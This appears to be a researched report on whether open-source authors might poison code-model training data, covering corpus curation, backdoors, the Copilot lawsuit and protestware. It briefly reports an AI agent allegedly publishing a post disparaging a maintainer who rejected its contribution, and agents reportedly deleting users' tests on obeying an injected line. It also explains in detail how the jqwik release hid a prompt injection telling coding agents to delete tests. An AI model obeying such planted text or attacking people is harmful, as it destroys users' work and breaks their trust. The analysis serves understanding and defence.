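# Data poisoning of code models by aggrieved open-source authors

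## How public code becomes training data, and what poisoning it means

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves worse or differently. Code models are language models that write, complete, search or explain software. They learn largely from programs that authors put online for other people to use. Many of those authors resent this, and they can change their public repositories (the folders that hold a project's files and their history) at any time without asking anyone. Some might be resentful enough to poison the data. Whether that would change any model depends first on how code gets from a repository into a model.

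### From a repository to a model

A model's training corpus is the collection of text and code it learns from. Companies rarely describe theirs in detail. The best-documented example is The Stack, a public corpus from BigCode. BigCode is an open research collaboration overseen by the software company ServiceNow and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Suppose a maintainer keeps a small date-parsing library on GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site, under the MIT licence.

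A maintainer does not have to submit code for it to become training data. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took 220.92 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity between 2015 and March 2022, then spent months trying to download the repositories. They got 137.36 million; owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. Scraped data is then curated, which means it is selected, filtered and stripped of duplicates to produce a training corpus.

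BigCode first removed exact duplicates. It compared files by hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, and stored each distinct file once. The downloads contained 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion were distinct, because programmers often copy each other's code. If a thousand projects had copied the date library's main file unaltered, the thousand copies counted as one.

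Kocetkov and colleagues also filtered code by licence. They kept only code under permissive licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let others copy, modify and redistribute it under few conditions. They left out code under copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same terms, because copyleft advocates had objected strongly to model training. This reduced the code in the 30 programming languages they studied from over 29 terabytes to 3.1. The sorting was rough. Their licence detector found no licence in more than 80 percent of repositories, and they included a file if even one repository containing it was permissive, so a GPL file could get in despite its author's choice of licence if somebody had pasted it into an MIT project.

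Near duplicates are files that differ by a renamed variable or a new comment. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both files divided by the number that appear in either, or |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| for word sets A and B. Two files that share 90 distinct words out of 100 score 0.9. BigCode set the cutoff at 0.85 for the first version and estimated the scores with MinHash, because comparing billions of files pair by pair is impractical. This step removed 38.6 percent of the permissive files and more than half of their volume, leaving about 1.45 terabytes. The aim was to improve model quality. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a small model's pass@1 (the share of programming tasks a model solves on its first attempt) rose from 10.99 to 13.94 percent when Kocetkov and colleagues trained it on the deduplicated permissive data. As a side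 effect, someone who uploads the same bad file ten thousand times gains very little.

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built the Stack v2 dataset from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a study of what code models memorise, puts the complete dataset at about 67.5 terabytes.

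| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | BigCode's own downloads from GitHub | GitHub repositories in the Software Heritage archive |
| Age of the code | Downloads from November 2021 to June 2022 | Archive release of September 2023 |
| Licences | Permissive | Permissive, plus files with no licence |
| Languages | 30 at first, later 384 | 619 |
| Full size | 3.1 TB at first, later 6.4 TB | About 67.5 TB |
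| Other material | None | Issues, pull requests, notebooks, documentation, some general text |
| Malware scan | Not of the whole dataset | Yes |

For the second version, BigCode took only the latest revision of each project's main branch, as Software Heritage had last crawled it. A mistake in the date library therefore enters the corpus only if it was still there at the crawl, and it stays in the corpus even if the maintainer corrects it the next day. When several files were nearly identical, BigCode kept the one from the repository with the most stars and forks, which are rough signs of popularity on GitHub, so an established project's file tends to be kept over its imitators' copies.

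The quality filters mostly checked form. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped files that were machine-generated, had extremely long lines, or consisted mostly of encoded data, while 15 volunteers reviewed around 1,000 file types and rejected 130. A scan for known malware then removed 59,442 files, or 0.009 percent of 654 million. BigCode also honoured removal requests from 91 users and organisations. None of these steps tested whether a program did what its author said it did, which would be a far larger job. Ordinary bad code therefore gets in without malice. Of 10,000 Python files that Kocetkov and colleagues sampled from the first version, 0.7 percent did not compile. Anyone who wanted to poison such a corpus would be adding to existing errors.

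Training itself starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage, on a very large and mostly unvetted corpus. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the average error

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenₙ | the tokens before it),

where N is the number of tokens. Every token in the corpus pulls on the result, and the formula has no term for whether the author meant well. The largest model that Lozhkov and colleagues trained, StarCoder2-15B, had 913 billion distinct tokens to learn from and went through them about four and a half times. If the date library runs to 200,000 tokens, it makes up roughly one part in 4.6 million.

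Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as worked examples of fixing bugs. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, includes reinforcement learning as another stage, in which developers reward a model for good output, such as code that passes its tests. The date library is less likely to turn up in these stages, because people pick the material more deliberately. If it did, it would make up a larger share of the data, as one example among thousands rather than billions.

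### What the leading laboratories disclose

BigCode published identifiers for the source files behind StarCoder2, so the maintainer can check whether the date library is among them. The maintainer cannot do this for the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires, gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". It lists source code as a category but names no repositories. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic's equivalent summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) includes open-source software among the material the company's crawlers gathered between March 2024 and July 2026.

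AI developers generally disclose little about their training data. When enforcement of the European rule on public training-data summaries began in August 2026, the research group AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawled, although providers are asked to list them in the official template. California has had a disclosure law since January 2026, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early compliance as "broad and vague" at best. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Models that anyone can download are not much better. Mozilla's *The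 State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the full data recipe.

Some of the secrecy is commercial, and copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet, as Orr points out. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the same index, Google declined to name its public datasets because detailed reporting "can bring security vulnerabilities and facilitate data poisoning". The argument has some force, since attackers could use a list of sources to choose where to tamper, but secrecy also keeps outsiders who might spot tampering from knowing where to look.

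So The Stack is an imperfect stand-in for a commercial laboratory's training data. Such a laboratory may clean its code much more strictly than BigCode did. It may also use copyleft code, and it would have a reason to, because Kocetkov and colleagues found that the same small model reached a pass@1 of 16.60 percent when trained on code under all licences, compared with 13.94 percent on permissive code alone.

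### What counts as poisoning

Untargeted poisoning is meant to make a model slightly worse overall, rather than to cause one particular error. The poisoner does this by corrupting many of the examples the model learns from.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so the backdoor can go unnoticed for a long time. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers in code as patterns such as a variable name, a snippet of code or a word in a comment.

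A dataset watermark is a harmless marker that an owner places in data to show later that a model was trained on it. Mapmakers have long done something similar by drawing a tiny street that does not exist. The street does travellers no harm, but if it turns up on a competitor's map, the mapmaker knows where the competitor got it.

Untargeted poisoning makes a model perform worse on average over ordinary inputs than the same model trained on clean data, so a standard benchmark can in principle reveal it. A model with a backdoor behaves much like the clean model on ordinary inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output only when the input includes a trigger. A benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger will not detect the backdoor. A watermark can work the same way, with a harmless output and a trigger that the owner keeps private until there is a dispute. It differs from a backdoor in its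 purpose and effect, which may be hard to determine from the data alone.

Researchers have studied some of these kinds more than others. Chen and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on the security of code models and sorted the attacks mainly into backdoors and adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a finished model makes errors. This literature has treated attacks that simply make models worse, which may be all a protester wants, as a side issue.

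Prompt injection differs from poisoning, although news reports often confuse the two. It is text that a model reads while in use, not during training, and wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose the date library's documentation contained a line asking AI assistants to answer only in rhyme. An assistant that opened the file and complied would be following a prompt injection. Its internal numbers would not change, and the rhyming would stop once the maintainer deleted the line. Poisoning has no effect until somebody collects the file and trains a model on it, perhaps many months later. From then on, it can affect people who have never heard of the date library, and deleting the original does not undo it. An author can see a prompt injection work the same afternoon but may never find out whether poisoning worked.

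### The author as attacker

In most security research, the attacker is a stranger who opens accounts, uploads doctored files, and hopes a crawler picks them up. The attacker wants one specific result, usually insecure code in somebody else's product, and must work in secret because a developer who notices the files will remove them.

An aggrieved open-source author is much better placed to poison training data than a stranger. The account is real and may be fifteen years old. The project has a history of sensible changes, other software depends on it, and earlier versions are quite possibly in several corpora already. The signals curators use to tell good code from junk, such as the stars and forks in The Stack v2, also favor the author, who doesn't need to trick anyone into collecting the code.

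But the same assets also give a maintainer more to lose. Their name is attached to years of work and often to a livelihood, whereas a stranger can simply abandon an account. Poisoning can also harm the people who run the software. If the date library starts returning wrong dates, it breaks their programs today but affects a model next year, if ever. An author can try to avoid this by putting the bad material where no user will run it, but then it doesn't look quite like the rest of the project.

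Someone protesting against the use of their work often wants the protest to be seen, but model developers can learn from a public announcement which repository to leave out, so a hidden backdoor makes a poor protest. Openly spoiling the training data, with no specific target, suits a protest better. It is probably also easier to filter, at least when the author says where it is. Authors who want revenge more than attention would not face this problem, and there is no good way to count them in advance.

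### Four conditions for a real threat

For resentment to turn into damage, four things have to be true at once:

1. Someone is willing to act, and does more than talk about it.
2. A developer of code models collects the data.
3. The data survives curation.
4. It changes a model noticeably.

Poisoning harms a model only if an author is willing to do it, the method works, and crawlers collect the code. Even a furious maintainer with a clever method can't harm a model if no crawler visits the repository.

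The second condition looks like the easiest to meet. BigCode gathered code from on the order of a hundred million repositories without asking permission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they train on public code, though outsiders can't verify whether a given project was included. The first condition concerns people, and evidence for it has to come from what authors have done, because angry posts are easy to write. Whether the third is met depends on the corpus. The Stack's filters would catch mass copying and known malware, but they had no test for code that is well formed but wrong.

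The fourth condition needs a standard, because any change to the data slightly changes a model's weights. A reasonable standard is that someone other than the poisoner could detect the difference in the model's behaviour, either as a drop in pass@1 larger than the usual variation between training runs or as a trigger that reliably produces the hidden behaviour. If a model can reproduce one spoiled file from the date library but otherwise writes code as well as before, the condition is not met.

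## What public-code authors object to, and how they have responded

Programmers have been complaining about code models since 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, the first one that many people used. Their complaints vary from a maintainer wanting credit for a library to an administrator wanting a server to stop crashing. Poisoning would be a way to retaliate over some of these grievances but would do nothing for others, so judging who might be willing to do it requires separating them.

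### The complaints

The oldest complaint is that companies took code without asking and gave no credit for it. An open-source licence grants permission in advance, but on conditions. The most common condition is attribution, which requires anyone who passes on the code, or something derived from it, to include the author's name, copyright notice and licence. The MIT licence on the date library has this condition. Its maintainer may be glad to have strangers use the library for free and still object when a model produces twenty lines of it without attribution. BigCode's preference for permissive code doesn't resolve this complaint, because most permissive licences require attribution too.

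Authors who use copyleft licences also object that if a company can train a model on their code and treat the output as free of any terms, the duty to pass on the same terms has little effect. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, called this "open source laundering" in 2022. Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about why Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not trained Copilot on its own closed code. One commenter replied in *Not trained on MS closed source* (excors, 2022) that there were good reasons unrelated to copyright. GitHub acknowledged that the training data contained personal data and that Copilot occasionally repeated it, which would be a bigger problem with private code.

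The people who run project servers complain about traffic from crawlers, which are programs that download web pages automatically. *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (thelibre.news, 2025) collects accounts of how crawlers affected KDE, GNOME, Fedora and other well-known projects, including an account from DeVault. He reported that crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask them to keep out, and requested the pages that put the most load on a server, including every page of every project's change log. Each request came from a different address, so his staff could hardly tell the crawlers from people. Someone who is happy for models to learn from open code could still be angry about this.

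Maintainers also have to deal with what the trained models write. In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reported that a popular project used to get two or three security reports a week, and that some were now getting hundreds at once. Each report can take two to eight hours to check, so checking a hundred takes at least five weeks of full-time work, usually unpaid. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. He closed the programme that paid people for reports, then reopened it a month later without payment. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, turned down a contribution from an AI agent, the agent allegedly published a blog post disparaging him.

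This grievance may be easing in places. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that by April 2026 Stenberg was saying curl had stopped getting worthless AI reports and was getting more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI help. Somebody still has to fix the bugs that the good reports describe.

There is little evidence that open-source maintainers are angry about training data because they fear for their jobs, rather than because of concerns about consent. Some do earn money from their projects, and Gooding (2026) reported in November, in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, that ESLint, a widely used checker for JavaScript code, had ended its programme for paying contributors.

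Objections about consent, attribution and copyleft are objections to training, and corrupting code is at least aimed at that. It wouldn't lower anyone's server bill, since a crawler downloads a bad file as readily as a good one. It also wouldn't do much about junk bug reports, which come from people and agents using models that already exist.

### The Copilot lawsuit

GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, as a preview in June 2021 and began charging for it a year later. GitHub has said that the underlying OpenAI models learned from publicly available sources, including public repositories on its own site. Before the end of 2021, researchers had proposed CoProtector, a scheme for protecting repositories by poisoning them, and some programmers later went to court.

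In November 2022, anonymous programmers filed a class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. Most of their many claims failed early. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts. After two rounds of dismissals and amendments, two claims for breach of contract and one under the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) remained. Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim in June 2024, and the programmers appealed that ruling before the rest of the case was finished.

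The DMCA claim depends on section 1202(b), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without this information. According to *Doe 1 v. Github*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page on the appeal, the question is whether the provision covers only identical copies.

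On 16 September 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but upheld the dismissal. They reasoned that a name or notice can be "removed" only from a work that once carried it. Copilot composes new code from statistical patterns, so on their reading its output is a new work that never carried the plaintiffs' notice, even when it closely resembles their code.

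The programmers' second argument concerned what the companies did with the code while preparing it to train the model. This argument mattered most for authors who resent the training itself, but the judges declined to consider it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

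The industry association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting the companies, made a broad claim when it announced that the ruling "saves AI training". The body of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) is more careful, conceding that the decision is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code and that close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA had also argued that training on public code is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, but the ruling didn't depend on that argument.

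The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that cares about open software, had filed a brief against the programmers' reading of the law. Its writer Mullin (2026) called the result a big win for "internet users and programmers" in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The group worried that a narrow rule against stripping labels would become a new way to sue over any work that looks like another. Book and news publishers supported the programmers.

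The appeal did not change the status of the two contract claims. Four years after the programmers sued, the judges in the case have not decided whether training on open-source code violates an open-source licence.

### What GitHub trains on now

GitHub changed its terms while the appeal was under way. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained models on what individual users type into Copilot and what they get back, unless they opt out. The change covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but exempts business and enterprise customers, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). In a separate announcement, GitHub says it may collect, among other things, the code around the user's cursor, comments, file names and the repository's structure. It may share this data with Microsoft but not with outside AI companies. GitHub also says it had already trained on data from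 Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and that this had increased acceptance of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored there. But if the owner uses Copilot on a private project, GitHub can train on the snippets Copilot processes unless the owner has opted out.

Under the GitHub terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026, users grant GitHub and Microsoft the right to train AI models on the content they post. Users can opt out, but a later clause limits the opt-out to their interactions with Copilot, so a maintainer who opts out still cannot stop GitHub from training on code in public repositories.

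GitHub's terms don't restrict other companies' lawful use of public repositories either. A firm with 700 million or more monthly users that trains a commercial model on GitHub's public content must let GitHub use the firm's own public data in return, but individual authors get no similar exchange.

### The Stack Overflow protest

In one well-documented case, programmers altered their own work because they expected an AI company to use it. On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced that it would give OpenAI access to its archive. The archive held more than 59 million questions and answers, according to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*. Users couldn't tell from the wording whether their posts would become training data, and many assumed they would. A post announcing the deal on a sister site fell to a score of nearly −800,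 according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Your Community Selling You Out to AI?* (2024).

Some users then tried to withdraw their answers by editing them, since the site generally doesn't let people delete them. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one who replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended him for seven days. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) and Plagiarism Today give similar accounts. All three are probably describing one man, whom Plagiarism Today calls Ben, so the press coverage gives little indication of how many people joined in.

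On Server Fault, a related site for system administrators, a moderator called yagmoth555 wrote that the team had suspended "a lot" of users who were trying to delete everything they had written. Staff had told the moderators to suspend people for 30 days on a first offence, without warning, because undoing the edits took so long. The moderator sympathised somewhat and pointed the suspended users to the site's legal and data-protection form as a better way to protest. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, later put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. He had an interest in giving a low number, but nobody has published a better estimate.

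The protest probably had little effect on any model. If 300 people had each defaced 100 answers and nobody had repaired them, the 30,000 defaced posts would have made up about 0.05 percent of the archive. Moderators did repair defaced answers, often quickly. Stack Overflow had also published copies of the archive before the protest began, and OpenAI was getting its data from the company, which kept the earlier version of every post. A line of protest in place of an answer is also easy to filter out, and it teaches a model nothing false about programming. The protesters mostly seem to have wanted to withdraw their work, a milder aim than corrupting it.

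The Stack Overflow protest failed because the site, not the authors, controlled the text. Maintainers have more control over a code repository. GitHub's moderators don't routinely undo changes that the date library's maintainer makes, so a maintainer who defaced it would be much harder to stop. But doing so would break software that people rely on, while Stack Overflow's protesters risked a suspension and the loss of a few reputation points.

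### Lawful ways to refuse

Most authors who object do something less drastic than data poisoning. Few have sued. The Copilot case has five anonymous plaintiffs, although they hope to represent many more.

Changing the licence is easier, but may have little effect. A copyleft licence would bind a company that trains a model on the code only if courts came to treat the model as a derivative of its training data. A participant in *How to make sure that no AI model is training*, a discussion on the forum of the Android app catalogue F-Droid, called that "highly unlikely". A licence that forbids AI training isn't open source by the usual definition, which doesn't allow authors to rule out particular uses. It also wouldn't cancel the separate permission that authors give GitHub by posting there. There is no good count of projects that have changed their licences over this.

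An author can move to another host, such as Codeberg, a non-profit recommended in the F-Droid discussion for its work against scrapers. A new host isn't subject to GitHub's terms, but the code is still on the public web, and crawlers knocked one alternative, DeVault's SourceHut, offline. Making a repository private keeps later crawlers out, but it also ends the project as open source and can't recall existing copies. Under GitHub's terms, its licence to content ends when the author removes it, unless other users have already forked the repository. Again, there are no useful numbers on either response.

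Blocking crawlers is the response with the most evidence of real use. The table shows what several projects told thelibre.news or published themselves by early 2025.

| Project | What crawlers did | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| SourceHut | Caused outages, using tens of thousands of addresses | Put off other urgent work for weeks or months |
| KDE | Made its code server briefly unreachable for developers | Banned the browser version that the crawlers imitated |
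| GNOME | Probably sent most of 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours | Limited visitors who weren't logged in, then installed Anubis |
| Fedora | Took parts of its service down regularly for weeks | Blocked many address ranges, and at one point all of Brazil |
| Read the Docs | Accounted for about three quarters of 800 GB of daily traffic | Blocked all AI crawlers, saving about $1,500 a month |
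| Diaspora | Made about 70 percent of all requests | Found that crawlers got round limits and blocks |

Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small calculation before it shows the page. One reader hardly notices this, but the work adds up for a crawler that requests a million pages. At GNOME only 3 percent of requests passed, and the administrator Bart Piotrowski took this as a sign that the other 97 percent came from bots. That figure is more of an upper limit, since some people will have given up or had browsers that couldn't run the test. Anubis also delays some real visitors. One user reported waiting a minute for a page, and another, on a phone, reported waiting about two. Some site owners prefer to set traps that feed crawlers false text, which is much closer to poisoning.

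These defenses protect servers better than they protect code. Some of the crawlers may have been fetching pages to answer a chatbot user's question rather than to collect training data. A company that specifically wants the date library can download the whole repository, as any user would, without anyone noticing.

Notices asking AI companies to stay away work only if the companies choose to comply. The volunteer project ai.robots.txt keeps a list of AI crawlers and provides a ready-made robots.txt asking them to stay away, as well as server settings that block them. This works on crawlers that identify themselves accurately. A KDE administrator said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, while the ones that overwhelmed KDE posed as ordinary browsers. Diaspora's administrator, Dennis Schubert, accused AI crawlers in general of ignoring robots.txt and of changing their names once he blocked them.

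BigCode lets authors look up their GitHub username to see which of their repositories are in The Stack, and ask for their removal from future versions. Only 91 users and organisations had had their code removed by the second version, probably fewer than defaced their answers on Stack Overflow. The low number doesn't show that few authors object, because they have to have heard of The Stack to ask, and removal from it doesn't affect the copies that commercial laboratories keep.

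### How many would go further

The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about AI in 2026. Zorz reports that maintainers estimated about a quarter of the code changes submitted to them were "low quality or AI-generated", rising to nearly a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. That category can include good AI-generated changes, so the figures don't measure how much bad work AI has caused. Burnout was the top concern on the large projects.

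The same people mostly don't oppose AI itself. Three in four maintainers use it to help check submissions. About a third of projects have a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, while one in ten ban them. But more than half of maintainers said AI had not improved trust in their community.

Zorz describes no survey questions about whether respondents mind having their code used for training or whether they would poison it. The survey measures irritation with AI-written contributions, the grievance that poisoning would do least to address. Even a direct question about poisoning might not help much, because someone planning to do it in secret has good reason to say no, and someone who is merely angry can say yes without following through.

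Individual statements show that the idea has occurred to people, but not how many would act on it. *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, by the web author Bailey, gives an unusually clear account of how a complaint about consent can turn into sabotage. After learning that OpenAI had used his writing without permission, Bailey considered robots.txt and blocking addresses, but decided that neither would last. Copyright law, he wrote, had "failed us". He admired Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that models learn the wrong thing from them, and hoped that widespread use of such tools might push companies to ask first. For his own site, he proposed a hidden instruction to language models, which is prompt injection rather than poisoning, and he wasn't sure it would work. He was also writing about prose, which still reads normally with a hidden line in it, whereas altered code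 may still have to run.

In the F-Droid discussion, a participant asked how an author can publish open-source software and keep it out of training. The first person to reply said that no reliable protection exists. Another then suggested poisoning the code. A third objected that training depends on volume, so an author would need about as much bad code as good, and that this would cause more trouble for human reviewers than for the scrapers. Nobody in the discussion reported having tried it. Elsewhere, a few maintainers, including the Java testing library jqwik's author, have sabotaged their own packages, and their users had to deal with the consequences.

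## Maintainers who sabotaged their own packages: colors.js, node-ipc and jqwik

Protestware is software to which a maintainer has added behaviour as a protest. The known cases are evidence that some aggrieved authors will act, because these maintainers damaged work that carried their own names and accepted the consequences. The best-known cases, from 2022, were not about AI. In May 2026, however, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, aimed a protest at AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and change code with little supervision.

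### Two protests from 2022

Marak Squires wrote colors.js, a small library that colours text in a terminal, and faker.js, which generates fake names and addresses for tests. Programmers downloaded colors.js more than 20 million times a week from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. In 2020 Squires announced that he would stop supporting large companies for free, and told them to pay him or take over the code. In January 2022 he sabotaged both packages. The new version of colors.js went into an endless loop that printed gibberish, so programs that loaded it hung.

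Users noticed within days because their software had stopped working. They went back to earlier versions, GitHub temporarily suspended Squires's account, and volunteers continued faker.js under a new name. The sabotage took up some engineers' time at the companies he resented, but also the time of hobbyists and small projects that had never had the money to pay him.

Brandon Nozaki Miller maintained node-ipc, a package that lets programs on the same computer exchange messages. In March 2022, in protest at Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he released versions that estimated a user's location from their internet address and overwrote files if the location was in Russia or Belarus. Because the code selected users only by location, it put opponents of the invasion at as much risk as supporters. Miller removed the destructive code within about a day and replaced it with a component that left a message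 about peace on the user's desktop. Many people learned what had happened only about a week later, when the milder version reached users of Vue.js, a popular framework for building websites.

### What Link put into jqwik

jqwik is a tool for property-based testing. In an ordinary test, a programmer supplies an input and the expected result. In a property-based test, the programmer states a general rule, for instance that writing a date out as text and reading it back gives the same date, and the tool tries the rule on many generated inputs. Johannes Link, a German developer, was its sole maintainer.

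Link objected to generative AI as a whole. In November 2025 he published a long essay on its ethics. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* quotes the essay's list of harms, which includes energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and the "dubious handling of intellectual property". The essay doesn't appear to have been mainly about anybody training on jqwik.

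On 25 May 2026, Link released jqwik 1.10.0 on Maven Central, the main public registry for Java packages. Whenever this version's test engine ran, it printed an extra line with an instruction for AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code, which was prompt injection rather than data poisoning.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing build. The agent runs the tests and captures the text they print. That text enters the model's input with the programmer's request, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are output. If it takes Link's line for an instruction and has permission to change files, it deletes them. Unlike node-ipc, jqwik itself deleted nothing. *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), an analysis by the software-security company Snyk, calls the jqwik incident the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection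 in this way.

Link also added control codes that erased the line from an interactive terminal, so a person watching the tests run wouldn't see it, but an agent capturing the raw output would. But much testing runs unattended on servers that save the output to a log, and the line remained readable in those logs.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer who used jqwik, discovered the change on 27 May, two days after the release. An automatic update had installed the new version, and an odd line had appeared in the build logs. Batllet decompiled the package (turned the finished program back into readable code), found the lines responsible and reported them to Link and to the project behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

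### How much Link had disclosed

Link listed a warning under "Breaking Changes", the heading for changes that may stop existing software from working. It strongly discouraged using version 1.10 or later with coding agents. Ars Technica nevertheless calls the changes undocumented, and Snyk says the original release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour. Batllet acknowledged the warning in a comment that a reader of the technology site OSnews reproduced, but objected that it stated the policy without saying what the software would do.

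The source code was also public, and Link had given the new routine a name that made its purpose plain, so a programmer who read the code changes would have understood them. But few programmers do that for a minor update to a testing tool, and some users would not have known they had jqwik, because it was installed as a dependency of another package.

Link also had what he called an Anti-AI Usage Clause. According to The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests*, which summarises an article in The Register, Link said that the clause was on the project's website and GitHub front page for version 1.10. But Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*, relying on Gizmodo's reporting, connects it with the next version. The date matters for judging how fairly Link warned people, though less so for agents, since one that is only running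 tests may never open the project's website.

After Batllet's report, Link put the full text of the instruction into the release notes and explained that he had erased the line from the terminal to avoid disturbing human readers. In a later post he added that he personally did not want to see it. This explanation is believable, because a message printed on every test run is a nuisance, and someone intent on secrecy would have chosen a less obvious name for the routine. But the erasing also hid the line from a programmer watching an agent work in a terminal, who was the person best placed to stop the agent.

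### Whether anyone lost work

The reports conflict. According to The Executive Brief, agents obeyed the line and developers reported that logs and tests had disappeared. It lists the titles of complaints that Link had closed on GitHub, including "EMBEDDED MALWARE DESTROYED MONTHS OF WORK". But its account is second-hand and identifies no developer, project or agent. In remarks that TechSpot published, HD Moore, a veteran security researcher who runs the company runZero, also said that the line had probably deleted tests written by users, but he didn't point to a particular case either.

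On 2 June, Snyk said the impact appeared limited. In the only test run it described in any detail, Claude Code flagged the instruction, declined to act on it and traced it to the jqwik package.

Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, doubted the complaint about the lost months. One called it fake, without giving evidence. Another asked why the developer had no version control, which saves earlier versions of a project and normally makes deleted files easy to restore. But an agent with enough access can delete the local history too, and a project with no copy elsewhere would then lose everything.

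A single refusal by one company's agent is weak evidence about other agents, particularly older or weaker ones. Still, losing months of work would have required an agent that followed the instruction, permission to delete and no usable backup, all within the few days when 1.10.0 was the current version. Some users may have lost tests. The claim that months of work were lost is probably false, or at least unsupported by any log, repository or name.

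### The argument over it

Batllet objected that Link had chosen "a maximally destructive instruction" with no way to opt out and no suggestion that the agent should ask its user first. Batllet did not dispute that a maintainer may keep AI agents away from a project or test whether they respect its terms. But an agent has no interests of its own, Batllet argued, so the instruction harms the person whose files the agent deletes.

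Link replied that this was "openly communicated resistance" and invited his critics to sue him. He found it funny that supporters of generative AI would complain about someone deliberately destroying other people's work. According to The Executive Brief, he also said he had meant the instruction to remove only what bots had inserted, or at least to make the library unsafe for agents that its terms already excluded.

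The instruction covered jqwik tests in general, which users write by hand or with an agent's help. An agent following it literally would have had no reason to spare the handwritten ones. Some of Link's defenders on OSnews overlooked users' tests when they compared the deletion to repossession, arguing that it affected only his own code.

Other defenders blamed the agent. They argued on Slashdot that a line of text can't delete a file, and that an agent that follows any instruction it reads would eventually follow a criminal's. On this view, Link had exposed a weakness that the agent's users needed to know about. The argument has some merit, and Snyk itself advised restricting what agents can delete and treating the output of every tool as untrusted. But a harmless instruction, such as one asking the agent to print a warning, would have exposed the same weakness. Link chose deletion because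 he expected, or at least hoped, that some agents would carry it out.

jqwik's licence does little to support Link's case. It is the Eclipse Public License, which lets people use the software for any purpose. Several OSnews readers pointed out that Link was punishing a use his own licence allowed. One replied that models break the licence's conditions when they reproduce code without its terms. That is a serious complaint about the companies that train models, but it has little to do with a programmer whose agent runs jqwik's tests.

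Programmers also argued about whether Link had broken the law. Some on Hacker News thought he had clearly violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Others replied that he had never accessed anyone's computer and had told people not to use the library with agents. Most of them admitted they had no legal training, and Link is German, so the American law may not apply. On OSnews, readers added that the usual warranty disclaimer may not protect an author who causes damage on purpose. Nobody appears to have tested any of this in court.

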